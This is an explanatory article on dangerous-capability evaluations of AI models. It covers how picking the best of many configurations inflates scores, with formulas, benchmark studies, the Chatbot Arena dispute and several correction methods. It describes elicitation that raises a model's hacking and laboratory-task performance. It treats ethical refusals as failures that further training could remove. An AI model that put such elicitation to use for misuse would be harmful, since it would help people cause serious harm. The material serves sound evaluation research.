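# When the best score found by search is the right estimate of a model's capability for misuse

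## What is a best-of-search score?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help a person cause serious harm, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, or correcting a failed laboratory procedure, a task that normally requires a trained biologist. Developers, government bodies and independent testers run these evaluations before a model is released. Many of them vary the instructions, tools and settings, repeat the runs, and report the highest result, which is called a best-of-search score.

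People who read the score want to know what a malicious user could get out of the model. A long search can raise the score by finding a better way of using the model or by making a lucky result more likely, and readers can't tell which happened from the score alone.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) lists several kinds of test: question sets with automatic marking, longer written tasks such as drafting a laboratory protocol, tasks in simulated computer networks, attacks by human experts on a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a human user. Searching is easiest where marking is automatic, because an evaluator can then do thousands of runs.

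### The parts of a test

A language model only produces text. To test it on a practical task, an evaluator has to write a prompt, decide which tools the model may use, fix settings such as how long it may reason, and usually add a scaffold, which is a program that repeatedly passes the model's output to the tools and returns the results to the model until the task ends. One complete set of these choices is a configuration. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report their tests of AI models, tracked eight such choices, among them reasoning effort, tool use, scaffolding, prompting strategy and temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). Even two options for each would give 256 configurations.

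An attempt is one run of one configuration at one task. The same configuration can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, because the output is partly random. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but does not eliminate it. Results still vary, for instance with the way a provider batches requests, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that test advanced AI. One attempt can also include a good deal of trial and error. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let a model submit up to 999 answers within one run, and in one version of the experiment they told it after each answer whether it was right.

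The judge is whatever then marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For software tasks, McFadyen and colleagues used unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves as it should). For capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string, they checked whether the model had found the string. No program could check the answers to medical questions or to expert-level questions from many academic disciplines, so a second language model marked them.

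The score has consequences when a developer or regulator sets a risk threshold, a level of measured capability at which they require stronger safeguards. A difference of two percentage points can then change what the developer must do, so it matters where those points came from. Evaluators have no settled procedure for determining this. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments on draft guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, described consistent practices in the field as only beginning to emerge.

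### Why evaluators search

A poor configuration makes a model look less capable than it is. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, gave examples of such "spurious failures" in its 2024 guidelines. A formatting bug in the scaffold might cut off the task instructions. The model might refuse on ethical grounds, though a small amount of further training would probably remove that tendency. It might also submit its answer unchecked with most of its token budget unused (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). None of these failures shows that the model was incapable of the task, and a motivated user could fix each of them.

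Evaluators use the word "elicitation" for getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. NAAIMES uses it a little more broadly, for bringing out a model's abilities to whatever level the question requires, which may be below the upper limit. The techniques range from better prompts to teams of model instances that criticise one another's work. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance by about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power for training would.

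The institute's own results also show sizeable effects. According to its trends report, the best scaffolds from outside developers in late 2024 raised average success on a public set of software engineering tasks by almost 40% over a minimal scaffold. The gap has since shown signs of closing. The institute could not tell whether scaffolds now matter less or whether the tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference.

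The budget for a test can affect the best score as much as the technique does. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network attack, The Last Ones, that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it until the evaluators allowed at least 30 million tokens. A tester with a cap of 10 million would have recorded no completions and might have concluded that the models lacked the skill. Evaluators cap turns, tokens, time or money to keep tests affordable and comparable. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute warned that the usual caps may now understate what models can do in cyber tasks.

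The case for searching is strong, because a score from a single configuration depends on the configuration as much as on the model. METR therefore advised evaluators to run several versions of the model or the scaffold and use whichever performs best, or to justify testing only some of them. METR said these recommendations were reasoned guesses and that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method.

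NAAIMES warns that elicitation can go wrong in both directions. It can be too weak and underestimate the model, or it can overfit, so that the configuration suits the tasks in the test better than other tasks of the same kind.

### Two kinds of maximum

People use "best of n" for two operations that measure different things. The invented grid below illustrates the difference. It has a row for each of three configurations, a column for each of four tasks, and one attempt in each cell.

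| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration A | success | fail | fail | success | 50% |
| Configuration B | fail | success | fail | fail | 25% |
| Configuration C | fail | fail | success | fail | 25% |
| Any success? | yes | yes | yes | yes | 100% |

An evaluator who compares the rows of the grid picks configuration A and reports 50%, the highest average score of any configuration. This score measures how often one way of using the model works across many tasks. The evaluator could instead read down the columns and take the best attempt at each task. Each task has at least one successful attempt, so this score is 100%, even though no single configuration scores above 50%.

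The attempts in a column may also be repeated runs of one configuration. The share of columns with at least one success then estimates pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* calls pass rates of this kind the main statistic that the AI Security Institute reports from its tests of models before release. The institute's trends report generally averages attempts instead. If a model solved a task in three of ten attempts, the report entered 0.3 for that task, whereas pass@10 would have counted it as solved. Neither method is wrong, but NAAIMES makes the general point that the way an evaluator combines several attempts at a task changes what the test measures.

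Developers' reports also mix these conventions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) collected what several companies disclosed. OpenAI reported pass@12 for GPT-5 on capture-the-flag challenges, Anthropic reported pass@5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on long virology questions, and Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 parallel attempts in its cybersecurity tests. Such scores are not directly comparable to an average over single attempts.

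Best-of-n also has a narrower technical sense, which is keeping the highest-rated of n attempts at one task. Someone or something must rate the attempts. Pass@k doesn't require this, because the evaluator's judge counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeded, even if a user without the answer key couldn't have told which one did.

### The example of the 17%

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 100 hacking tasks with 50 configurations. Each configuration attempts each task once, for 5,000 attempts in total. Assume for now that the judge scores every attempt correctly. The winning configuration succeeds at 17 tasks, more than any other, so its score is 17%. The developer's risk threshold is 15%.

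The 17% is the highest success rate in any row, and it is compatible with very different shares of columns containing a success. The winner solved 17 tasks, so that share is at least 17%. If the other 49 configurations succeeded only at tasks among those 17, it is exactly 17%. Suppose instead that each of the 5,000 attempts had an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that all 50 attempts at a given task fail would then be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so the evaluator should expect a success in more than 99 of the 100 columns.

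Whether the model has crossed the threshold depends on how one reads the winner's score. On one reading, the 17% is high because of luck. The evaluator tested fifty configurations and kept the highest score, but each score varies somewhat around its configuration's true rate. Some of that variation comes from randomness in each attempt, and some comes from the choice of tasks, since another hundred might have suited the winner less well. Picking the highest score favors lucky results, so the winner's observed score tends to exceed its true rate, an effect called the winner's curse. *Frontier Lag* cites evidence that output settings can shift performance enough to reorder the leading models, and its list of settings includes the seed, the number that starts a program's random draws. Although one prompt can be better than another, a seed's success on these tasks gives no reason to expect success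 on others. On this reading, the model's true rate may be below 15% while the developer imposes safeguards meant for a stronger model.

The evaluator in the example has not guarded against this, because they used the same 100 tasks to choose the winner and to score it. NAAIMES tells evaluators to adjust configurations on one set of tasks and report results from another, and calls failing to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation".

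On the other reading, the best score stands because a malicious user can also try 50 prompts and scaffolds and keep what works. METR gave this as a reason for elicitation, since some users may try many ways to bring out a model's capabilities once a company deploys it widely. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in the Future of Life Institute's summary, asks developers for elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misuse actors. If such people would run the same search as the evaluator and find the same best setup, then a figure that leaves out the search measures only what a user would get from one prompt. On this reading the model may well have crossed the threshold, and an evaluator who lowered the score to correct for luck could persuade the developer to skip safeguards it needs. How widely this reading applies depends on the attacker, however. The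 AI Security Institute points out that malicious actors differ widely in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power.

Both readings can be true at once. The winner may have a better prompt than the other 49 candidates and also have had lucky results.

Much of the disagreement about such a case arises because people use "the model's score" for four different quantities. One is the winner's observed score, 17%, which is the only one the evaluator can read directly from the results.

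The winner's rate on fresh tasks is how often the winning configuration would succeed at tasks of the same kind that were not used to choose it. An evaluator can estimate this rate by running the winner on new tasks, which gives a held-out score. The held-out score will also vary by chance, but the evaluator has not selected it for being high.

The best configuration is the one of the 50 that would succeed most often over an unlimited supply of such tasks, and its true rate is how often it would succeed on them. It may not be the winner of the search, because it could have scored 14% through bad luck while a slightly worse configuration scored 17%. The winner's true rate is therefore at most the best configuration's.

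Another quantity is the chance that at least one of many tries succeeds at a chosen target. An attacker who wants to break into one particular company's network would care about this chance, which is measured for that target rather than averaged over tasks. If the attacker can keep trying and each try is independent, it can approach certainty even for a configuration that succeeds only one time in ten. It can also stay at zero through a thousand tries if the target requires something the model cannot do.

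## How much does picking the winner inflate its score?

The idea of a winner's curse comes from auctions for oil leases. In *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971), Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at an oil company, considered auctions in which several companies bid for the same tract. Each company estimates how much oil the tract holds. Some estimates are too high and some too low, even if they are right on average. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner has usually overestimated the oil and pays too much.

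Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that the effect also occurs outside auctions. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The same applies to an evaluator who picks the configuration with the highest score. Researchers in genetics and clinical trials have long allowed for the effect, but *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as largely unexamined in tests of language models.

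### A formula for the excess

In the simplest case, n configurations are equally good. Each succeeds at a share p of tasks of a certain kind and attempts m such tasks, once each. Its observed score is p plus an error, whose typical size is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/m).

With enough tasks, the errors roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. If they are also independent of one another, the winner is the configuration with the largest of n independent errors. The expected size of that largest error is c(n) standard errors, where c(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. So:

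expected score of the winner ≈ p + c(n) × √(p(1 − p)/m)

For a single configuration, c(n) is zero because there is nothing to choose between. It rises to 0.56 for two configurations, 1.54 for 10, 2.25 for 50 and 2.51 for 100.

This is enough to explain the 17% in the running example. Suppose that all 50 configurations truly succeed at 10% of tasks. With 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 3 percentage points. The largest of 50 errors should be about 2.25 standard errors, or 6.75 points, which puts the winner's expected score at about 17%. (This uses a normal approximation. An exact calculation gives 17.2%.) Although no configuration is truly better than 10%, the winner would score at least 15%, the developer's risk threshold, in about 98 of 100 such searches.

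The table applies the formula to other searches in which every configuration has a true rate of 10%.

| Configurations | c(n) | Excess with 20 tasks | Excess with 100 tasks | Excess with 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 6.9 points | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10.3 points | 4.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 15.1 points | 6.8 points | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 16.8 points | 7.5 points | 3.4 points |

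The inflation depends much more on the number of tasks than on the number of configurations. With 100 tasks, doubling the search from 50 to 100 configurations adds less than one point to the inflation, while cutting the tasks from 100 to 20 adds more than eight. A modest search on a small test can therefore inflate a score more than a very wide search on a large one.

The formula underestimates the inflation when tests are small and success rates are low, because success counts can't fall below zero but can run well above the average. With 50 configurations and 20 tasks, an exact calculation gives about 17 points, compared with the formula's 15.

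### What makes the excess smaller

The excess is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) prove in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* that, for normally distributed errors, this holds whether or not the candidates' errors are independent. Repeating the attempts on the same tasks reduces the excess less, because it averages out the randomness of individual attempts but not the advantage of a prompt that happens to suit these 100 tasks better than others of their kind.

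The excess also shrinks when the configurations share their errors. All 50 face the same 100 tasks, so if those tasks are easier than usual, all the scores rise together. Picking the highest score inflates the result only through errors that differ between configurations. In an extreme case, every configuration might always solve the same 10 tasks and never solve the other 90, so all 50 would score exactly 10%. That score could still misrepresent the model if the tasks were unusual, but picking the highest would not have inflated it.

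If every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), the excess in the formula is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In the example, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the excess from 6.75 points to about 4.8, and the winner's expected score from 17% to just under 15%.

Estimates of this correlation have to use the score that decides the winner. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, trained variants of the same small model and tested them on two benchmarks, one with 14,042 general-knowledge questions and the other with 1,319 mathematics problems. Across all the questions, the variants' results had a correlation of about 0.90. But the score used for ranking gave the two benchmarks equal weight. The smaller benchmark was noisier and accounted for 91% of the random variation in that score, and the variants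 agreed much less on its problems. The correlation of the ranking scores was only 0.46. In the running example, the winner's score would be inflated by about 2 points if the correlation were 0.90 and by about 5 points if it were 0.46.

Even 0.46 may be the wrong figure, because the correlation depends on what one resamples. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects of the general-knowledge test instead of single questions, the correlation of the ranking scores rose to 0.92. They also calculated how large a lead the best of 27 related variants would need to count as statistical evidence of a real advantage. It was the same lead that the best of 5 to 19 independent variants would need, depending on the correlation they assumed.

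Real differences between configurations also reduce the excess. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated models tested on 500 tasks. When the true success rates were 50% and 50.5%, the winner's score exceeded its true rate by about 1.25 points on average, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the rates were 50% and 60%, the better model almost always won, and the average excess was less than 0.01 points. de la Pena and colleagues prove that, for a given pattern of errors, differences in true ability can only lower the expected excess of the top score over the best candidate's true rate, so this excess is largest when the candidates are equally good.

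Most searches fall between equal candidates and one clear leader. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for these cases. Let s be the standard deviation of the configurations' true rates, and e the standard error of the part of each score specific to one configuration. If the true rates and these errors are normally distributed, the winner's score will exceed its true rate by an average of c(n) × e²/√(s² + e²). When s is zero, this is the earlier formula. As s grows, luck accounts for less of the winner's lead, and the evaluator has more to gain from searching.

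A winning score of 17% can therefore come from very different sets of configurations. The three invented sets below each have 50 configurations, 100 tasks and independent errors.

| True rates of the configurations | Expected score of the winner | Expected true rate of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| All 10% | about 17% | 10% |
| Average 8%, standard deviation 3 points | about 17% | about 13% |
| One at 17%, the other 49 at 5% | about 17% | above 16% |

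When the rates are spread around 8%, the search has found a configuration well above the average, though its score is still about 4 points too high. When one configuration stands out, the luckiest of the other 49 will typically score around 10%, so the standout nearly always wins and its score is close to its true rate. Only in this last case is the winner's true rate above the 15% threshold. We can't tell which case applies from the 17% alone, but the other scores help, because the average of all 50 would be about 10% in the first case, 8% in the second and 5% in the third. Methods for correcting the winner's score use this kind of information or fresh tasks.

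### Measurements on benchmarks

Xu and colleagues estimated this inflation on 14 public benchmarks of software engineering, customer service, instruction following and general chat. For each benchmark, they had every model's result on every task. They drew thousands of random samples of the tasks, picked the winner in each sample, and recorded how far its score in the sample exceeded its score on the full set. They then rescaled for the smaller number of tasks in a sample to estimate how much luck had added to the leader's published score.

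The estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 points on a chat benchmark with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on an instruction-following test with 50 tasks, and it exceeded one point on seven of the benchmarks. The instruction-following test compared 81 models, and the method could not distinguish 19 of them from the leader. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, the estimate was 0.90 points, which lowered the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%.

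The simplest formula would give a much larger excess, about 5 points, if all 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified were equally good and had independent errors. But most entries were clearly worse than the leaders, so they had little chance of winning by luck. Xu and colleagues could not tell the top 13 entries apart, and even 13 equally good entries with independent errors would have produced an excess of about 3 points. Shared errors and the remaining differences among the leaders probably account for the rest of the gap.

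Two customer-service benchmarks in the same study had 114 tasks and seven models each. On the retail version, five models were close together at the top, and the estimated excess was 2.2 points. On the telecommunications version, one model had a clear lead with 98%, and the estimated excess was about 0.2 points. That lead explains only part of the difference, because a score near 100% also has a smaller standard error.

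These figures depend on a statistical method, but Xu and colleagues also measured the excess directly. They randomly split each benchmark's tasks into halves, chose the winner on one half and scored it on the other. Across the 14 benchmarks, with 200 splits each, the winner scored an average of 2.38 points higher on the half used to choose it than on the other half. The excess should be smaller on the full benchmarks, because halving the tasks makes it about 1.4 times as large.

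Such close competition is common on leaderboards. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of models that were adjacent on a widely used ranking and came from different developers. In 391 of the pairs, the lead was too small to count as statistical evidence that one model was better, even before adjusting for selection.

Leaderboard entries are mostly different models, whereas an evaluator tries many ways of running one model. These configurations may be closer in ability than the leaderboard entries, which would inflate the winner's score more, or share more of their errors, which would inflate it less.

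### Measurements on searches over prompts

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, is closer to the evaluator's situation. It reports experiments with two small language models on three text classification tasks, using up to 100 candidate prompts and 20 to 200 test items. The inflation in the winning prompt's score grew with the number of prompts and was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items. On one task, the best of 100 prompts scored 8.8 points above its true accuracy when it was chosen using 100 items.

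According to the preprint, a pool of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. Prompts written by a language model were much more alike than prompts written by hand or made by rewording other prompts. The low number of effective draws is hard to reconcile with the 8.8-point inflation. With 100 items, the standard error can't be more than 5 points, so the best of 3.5 independent draws should be inflated by less than 5 points. The preprint also says that real pools inflate the score more than in the textbook case of independent candidates, but a pool with so few effective draws should inflate it less. Its results support the general pattern better than any particular count of effective draws.

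Hu and Tang studied a search that builds on its own results. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of the current instruction, and the best of them replaced it if it scored higher on a small set of test items. The search ran for 20 rounds on the same items. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 items not used in the search. They wrote down their main hypotheses before the runs and tested four combinations of model and task, with eight repetitions of each.

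When the search loops used 16 items to choose which instruction to keep, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on the 600 separate ones. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Picking the best of 80 equally good candidates with independent errors could inflate the winner's score by as much as 30 points on 16 items, so the inflation in these loops was well below the worst case.

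Hu and Tang's formula also predicted fairly well how much the improvement from the first accepted change was overestimated. When the change was accepted based on 16 items, the improvement measured on those items exceeded the real one by 9.1 points on average, and the formula predicted 9.0. For individual combinations of model and task, the formula was off by several points.

Once the current instruction had won a round, later changes were overstated less than the formula predicted. This was probably because luck had already inflated the current instruction's score on those 16 items, which made it harder for a new version to win by luck. Hu and Tang describe this as a possible mechanism that their experiments did not isolate.

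The same problem appeared when Hu and Tang ran GEPA, an existing program that rewrites a prompt after examining its failures, and used 16 items to choose the final version. On one classification task, the score improved by 38.8 points on those items but by only 19.2 on separate items. On another task, it improved by 18.8 points on the 16 items but by only 1.2 on separate ones.

An evaluator who improves a scaffold round by round on the same tasks is running a loop of this kind. The inflation could be worse than in the loops above, because Hu and Tang showed the model examples of failure from separate items. A person or program that sees which test tasks the model failed can write hints for those tasks. The formulas in this section give no upper limit on how much that could inflate the score.

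### The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The best-known argument about this effect concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, on a scale where a model with a 100-point lead would win about 64% of comparisons. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies privately tested many variants of a model there and published the score of only one. It counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4.

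Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with scores centred on 1200 and plotted how the highest score rose as a company tested more of them. They report a rise of about 50 points for 20 variants in their main text, but about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary of findings.

LMArena's operators rejected these numbers. Their *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says the original plot merely took the maximum of random draws whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In their text, Singh and colleagues describe a fuller procedure, with simulated votes and the site's own scoring model. LMArena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and said it would fade as new votes came in.

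*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note, makes the more important criticism, which is that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with random error in their scores. Singh and colleagues do describe variants whose true skill differs. If a company tests 20 such variants and publishes the best, the top score rises partly because the company has found a better model. The note treats that part of the rise as harmless, because a benchmark is supposed to help people find the best model. The note's own simulation used identical variants, so that any rise had to come from luck.

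The dispute is therefore about how much of the spread between variants was real, which a plot of the highest score can't show. If the variants are identical, the formula for equal candidates gives a rough check. With 3,000 votes and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, or roughly 6 points on the site's scale. The best of 50 identical variants should then score about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's 11 points and far below 50 or 100 points.

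Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the site itself. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and the two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped. The margins were about 21 points either way, which suggests a standard error of 10 or 11, so a gap of 17 points between identical models is unremarkable. But with scores that uncertain, a company that published the best of 50 identical variants could expect to gain about 24 points from luck. This gain depends on how many votes each variant has received when the company chooses.

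Votes cast after a model is selected reduce the inflation in its score, because they did not affect the selection. If the model has received as many votes since selection as before, and its score weights all votes equally, about half of the inflation remains. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the selected model's score provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

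The critics are right that the simulation overstates the effect when read as a measure of luck. It is still unclear how much Meta or anyone else gained in practice. Measuring that would require comparing each chosen variant's score at the time of the choice with its score on later votes alone, and Singh and colleagues did not have the private variants' scores. Even a lead that persisted in the later votes might reflect an ability to please the site's voters, which Singh and colleagues distinguish from general quality.

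### What carries over to dangerous-capability tests

These measurements cover software repair, customer service, text classification, school mathematics and chat. None comes from a dangerous-capability suite, so the figures can't be applied directly to a test of hacking or laboratory skills.

Dangerous-capability suites may contain only a few dozen tasks, because tasks that take an expert many hours are expensive to build and run. Having so few tasks would make the excess larger. With 20 tasks, 50 equally good configurations and a true rate of 10%, the excess would be about 11 points even if the correlation between scores were 0.5. The excess would be smaller if one configuration were much better than the rest, because its win would depend less on luck. A better scaffold could create such a gap. The AI Security Institute's results on software tasks showed that better scaffolds can improve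 a model's performance considerably.

Low success rates need particular care, since dangerous tasks are often ones that models rarely complete. If 50 configurations each have a true success rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the best score on a suite of 100 tasks should be nearly 4%. That is less than 3 percentage points too high, but almost four times the true rate.

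## What remains after the inflation is removed?

An evaluator who suspects that luck raised the winning configuration's score can test that configuration again on new tasks, or estimate the effect of luck from the existing results. Both methods estimate how often the configuration would succeed on new tasks, but they require different resources and assumptions.

In a variant of the running example, an evaluator again tries 50 configurations on 100 tasks, but the configurations now differ in their true success rates. These rates follow a normal curve with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and each observed score also has an independent random error of typically 3 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The highest of the 50 should lie about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, at 19.5%.

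Real differences account for half of the variance in these scores, so on average half of the winner's 9.5-point lead over the mean is real. Its expected true rate is therefore about 14.8%, and a good correction should bring the observed 19.5% down to near that figure.

### Testing the winner on new tasks

The simplest method is to freeze the winning configuration, run it on tasks that played no part in choosing it, and report that score. The score is right on average, regardless of how the evaluator searched or how the true rates are distributed, as long as the new tasks are of the same kind and the evaluator uses them only once. If the evaluator dislikes the result, tests the runner-up on the same new tasks and reports the better score, those tasks have become part of the search.

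A held-out score is right on average, but any single score can be imprecise. With 100 new tasks and a true rate of 14.8%, the standard error is about 3.6 points, so a score of 11% or 18% wouldn't be surprising. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 1,260 tasks.

Hu and Tang measured this trade-off in prompt-rewriting loops that used 16 items for selection. They scored the starting instruction and a late one on 64 items that the loop had never used, which took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the search. This removed the average bias in the reported improvement and reduced the typical (root-mean-square) error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error was still as large as a typical improvement, and they estimate that reliably measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

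When new tasks are too expensive, the evaluator can split the existing ones, using one half to choose the winner and the other to score it. But choosing on fewer tasks leads to worse choices. In the variant, choosing on 50 tasks would raise the typical error of each score to 4.2 points and lower the winner's expected true rate from 14.8% to 13.9%. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, found a larger loss in simulations modelled on a trial of job training at 13 American sites. Choosing the best site with half of the data reduced the chosen site's average true benefit by more than a quarter.

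In a dangerous-capability test, this loss makes the model look safer than it would to someone who chose with all the data. Hu and Tang found that the size of the practice set can matter. On one classification task, their loops with a small model achieved a real improvement of 13.7 points when they used 16 practice items for selection and 24.2 points with 256. On school mathematics problems, the larger set made no clear difference.

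### Splitting the tasks many times

The result of a single split depends on which tasks land in which half. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, reduce this dependence by repeating the split, in a method called SIREN. After the search ends, the evaluator freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a pool of tasks that the search did not use. The evaluator scores the candidates on a random half of the pool and gives higher weights to those with higher scores, then uses these weights to average the candidates' scores on the other half. In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues averaged the results of ten random splits. A further calculation estimates the uncertainty without rerunning the search.

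Zhang and colleagues start by asking how well, on average, a search's output would perform on fresh tasks if someone reran the whole search with the same budget and used whatever it returned. That question suits misuse testing well, but SIREN's guarantees are narrower. They apply only to the shortlist that this particular search produced, and another run might have produced a better or worse one.

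The weights in the main experiments also barely favoured the better candidates. Each candidate's weight was proportional to e raised to the power of its score, with scores between 0 and 1. Two prompts that succeed at 10% and 20% of tasks would get weights of about 47% and 53%, for an average success rate of about 15%, although an attacker would use the better prompt. In the variant, the weighted average would be about 10.1%, almost the same as for a configuration picked at random.

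An evaluator can change a setting to put more weight on the leading candidates. Zhang and colleagues used smooth weights because they gave more reliable margins of error. In simulations with nearly tied candidates, intervals based on smooth weights contained the true value 93.7% to 96.0% of the time, compared with as little as 89.8% for intervals based on picking a single winner.

The choice of weights also affects how to interpret the results. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on mathematics questions, using random search over prompts. Reporting the highest score gave a result 3.06 points higher than SIREN's weighting rule would give over very many splits. But repeated splitting with a single winner in each split also gave a result 2.25 points higher than SIREN's, even though it never scored a winner on the tasks used to choose it. Most of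 the 3.06 points therefore probably comes from using a winner instead of a blend. Zhang and colleagues also caution that such gaps are not purely estimation error. For a misuse test, repeated splitting with a single winner is closer to what an attacker would do.

### Estimating the luck from existing results

The correction that Xu and colleagues applied to public benchmarks needs no new runs, only every configuration's result on every task. It is a form of the bootstrap, a family of methods that estimate uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data already collected. The evaluator makes thousands of random draws, each taking m of the N tasks with replacement. Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, which is 63 for a test of 100 tasks. Each draw includes all the configurations' results on the chosen tasks, so any errors the configurations share remain shared. For each draw, the evaluator finds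 the configuration with the highest score and calculates how far that score exceeds the same configuration's score on the full test. The evaluator then averages these differences. Because a test with more tasks has less inflation, the evaluator multiplies the average by √(m/N) before subtracting it from the best score on the full test.

The draws are smaller than the test because the observed gaps between configurations are partly luck. Full-size draws would reproduce those gaps as if they were real, so the leader would keep first place too often and the correction would be too small. Smaller draws are noisier, so close competitors change places more often. If the draws are too small, configurations that really differ also change places, and the correction becomes too large. Xu and colleagues know of no general rule for the best size. In their simulations, draws of size N^0.9 gave an error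 within 8% of the lowest they found, except when all the models were exactly equal.

In the variant, a normal approximation suggests that this method would subtract about 4.5 points. The true excess averages 4.8.

Xu and colleagues checked the method on their random half-splits, where the winner had scored an average of 2.38 points too high on the half used to choose it. A correction calculated from that half alone reduced the difference to 0.73 points. They also simulated benchmarks resembling SWE-bench Verified, in which they knew every model's true rate. There, the correction reduced the winner's average excess from 1.41 to 0.21 points, but it reduced the typical error for a single winner only from 1.97 to 1.55. The method is much better at removing the average bias than at estimating a particular winner's true rate.

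The method can also correct too much. In the simulation of two models with true rates of 50% and 60%, it subtracted about 0.18 points, although the real excess was less than 0.01.

The method also assumes a fixed list of candidates and tasks drawn independently from one population. If an evaluator rewrites a scaffold after seeing which tasks it failed, the later candidates depend on those tasks. Resampling the tasks doesn't repeat the rewriting, so the correction may miss much of the inflation.

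A simpler calculation, called shrinkage, moves the winner's score toward the average of all the scores. In the variant, half the variance in scores comes from real differences, so halving the winner's lead over the average gives an estimate of 14.8%. Hu and Tang tried shrinkage on candidates from searches that had used 256 items, picking winners by their scores on only 16 of those items. It reduced the average error in the winners' measured advantages from 5.0 points to at most 0.6.

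Shrinkage relies on the true rates roughly following an assumed distribution, usually a normal curve. In the earlier case of one configuration at 17% and 49 at 5%, the same calculation would lower a winning score of 17% to about 10%, even though 17% was correct. This would be a bad mistake in a misuse test, because the evaluator is looking for an unusually effective scaffold. Andrews and colleagues found a similar weakness when they simulated the selection of neighbourhoods with good economic prospects for children. Some areas departed from the normal curve more than others, and intervals from this kind of method contained the true value only 1% of the time in one area and just over 80% of the time in the best.

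### A range for the winner's true rate

Andrews and colleagues developed intervals that account for selection without assuming how the true rates are distributed. Their conditional method uses the winner's lead over the runner-up. Suppose the winner scored 17%, the runner-up scored 16%, and the standard error is 3 points. The winner needed a score above 16% to win, so the method considers only scores above 16%. It then finds the true rate for which 17% would be the median of those scores, which is about 11.5%. If the runner-up had scored 10%, the cut-off would hardly matter and the estimate would stay at about 17%. The method therefore barely changes the estimate for a clear winner, whereas shrinkage would lower it.

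But if the runner-up is close, the conditional interval can be very wide. With scores of 17% and 16%, the 95% interval would run from below zero to about 22%, so it would give almost no information about how low the true rate might be.

The interval is wide because it must contain the true rate in 95% of the searches that this particular configuration wins. An unconditional interval only has to contain the winner's true rate in 95% of all searches, whichever configuration wins. One way to build an unconditional interval is to make the intervals for all 50 configurations wide enough that, in 95% of searches, every one of them contains its configuration's true rate. With independent errors, that takes about 3.3 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 2, which gives a range from 7% to 27% in this example.

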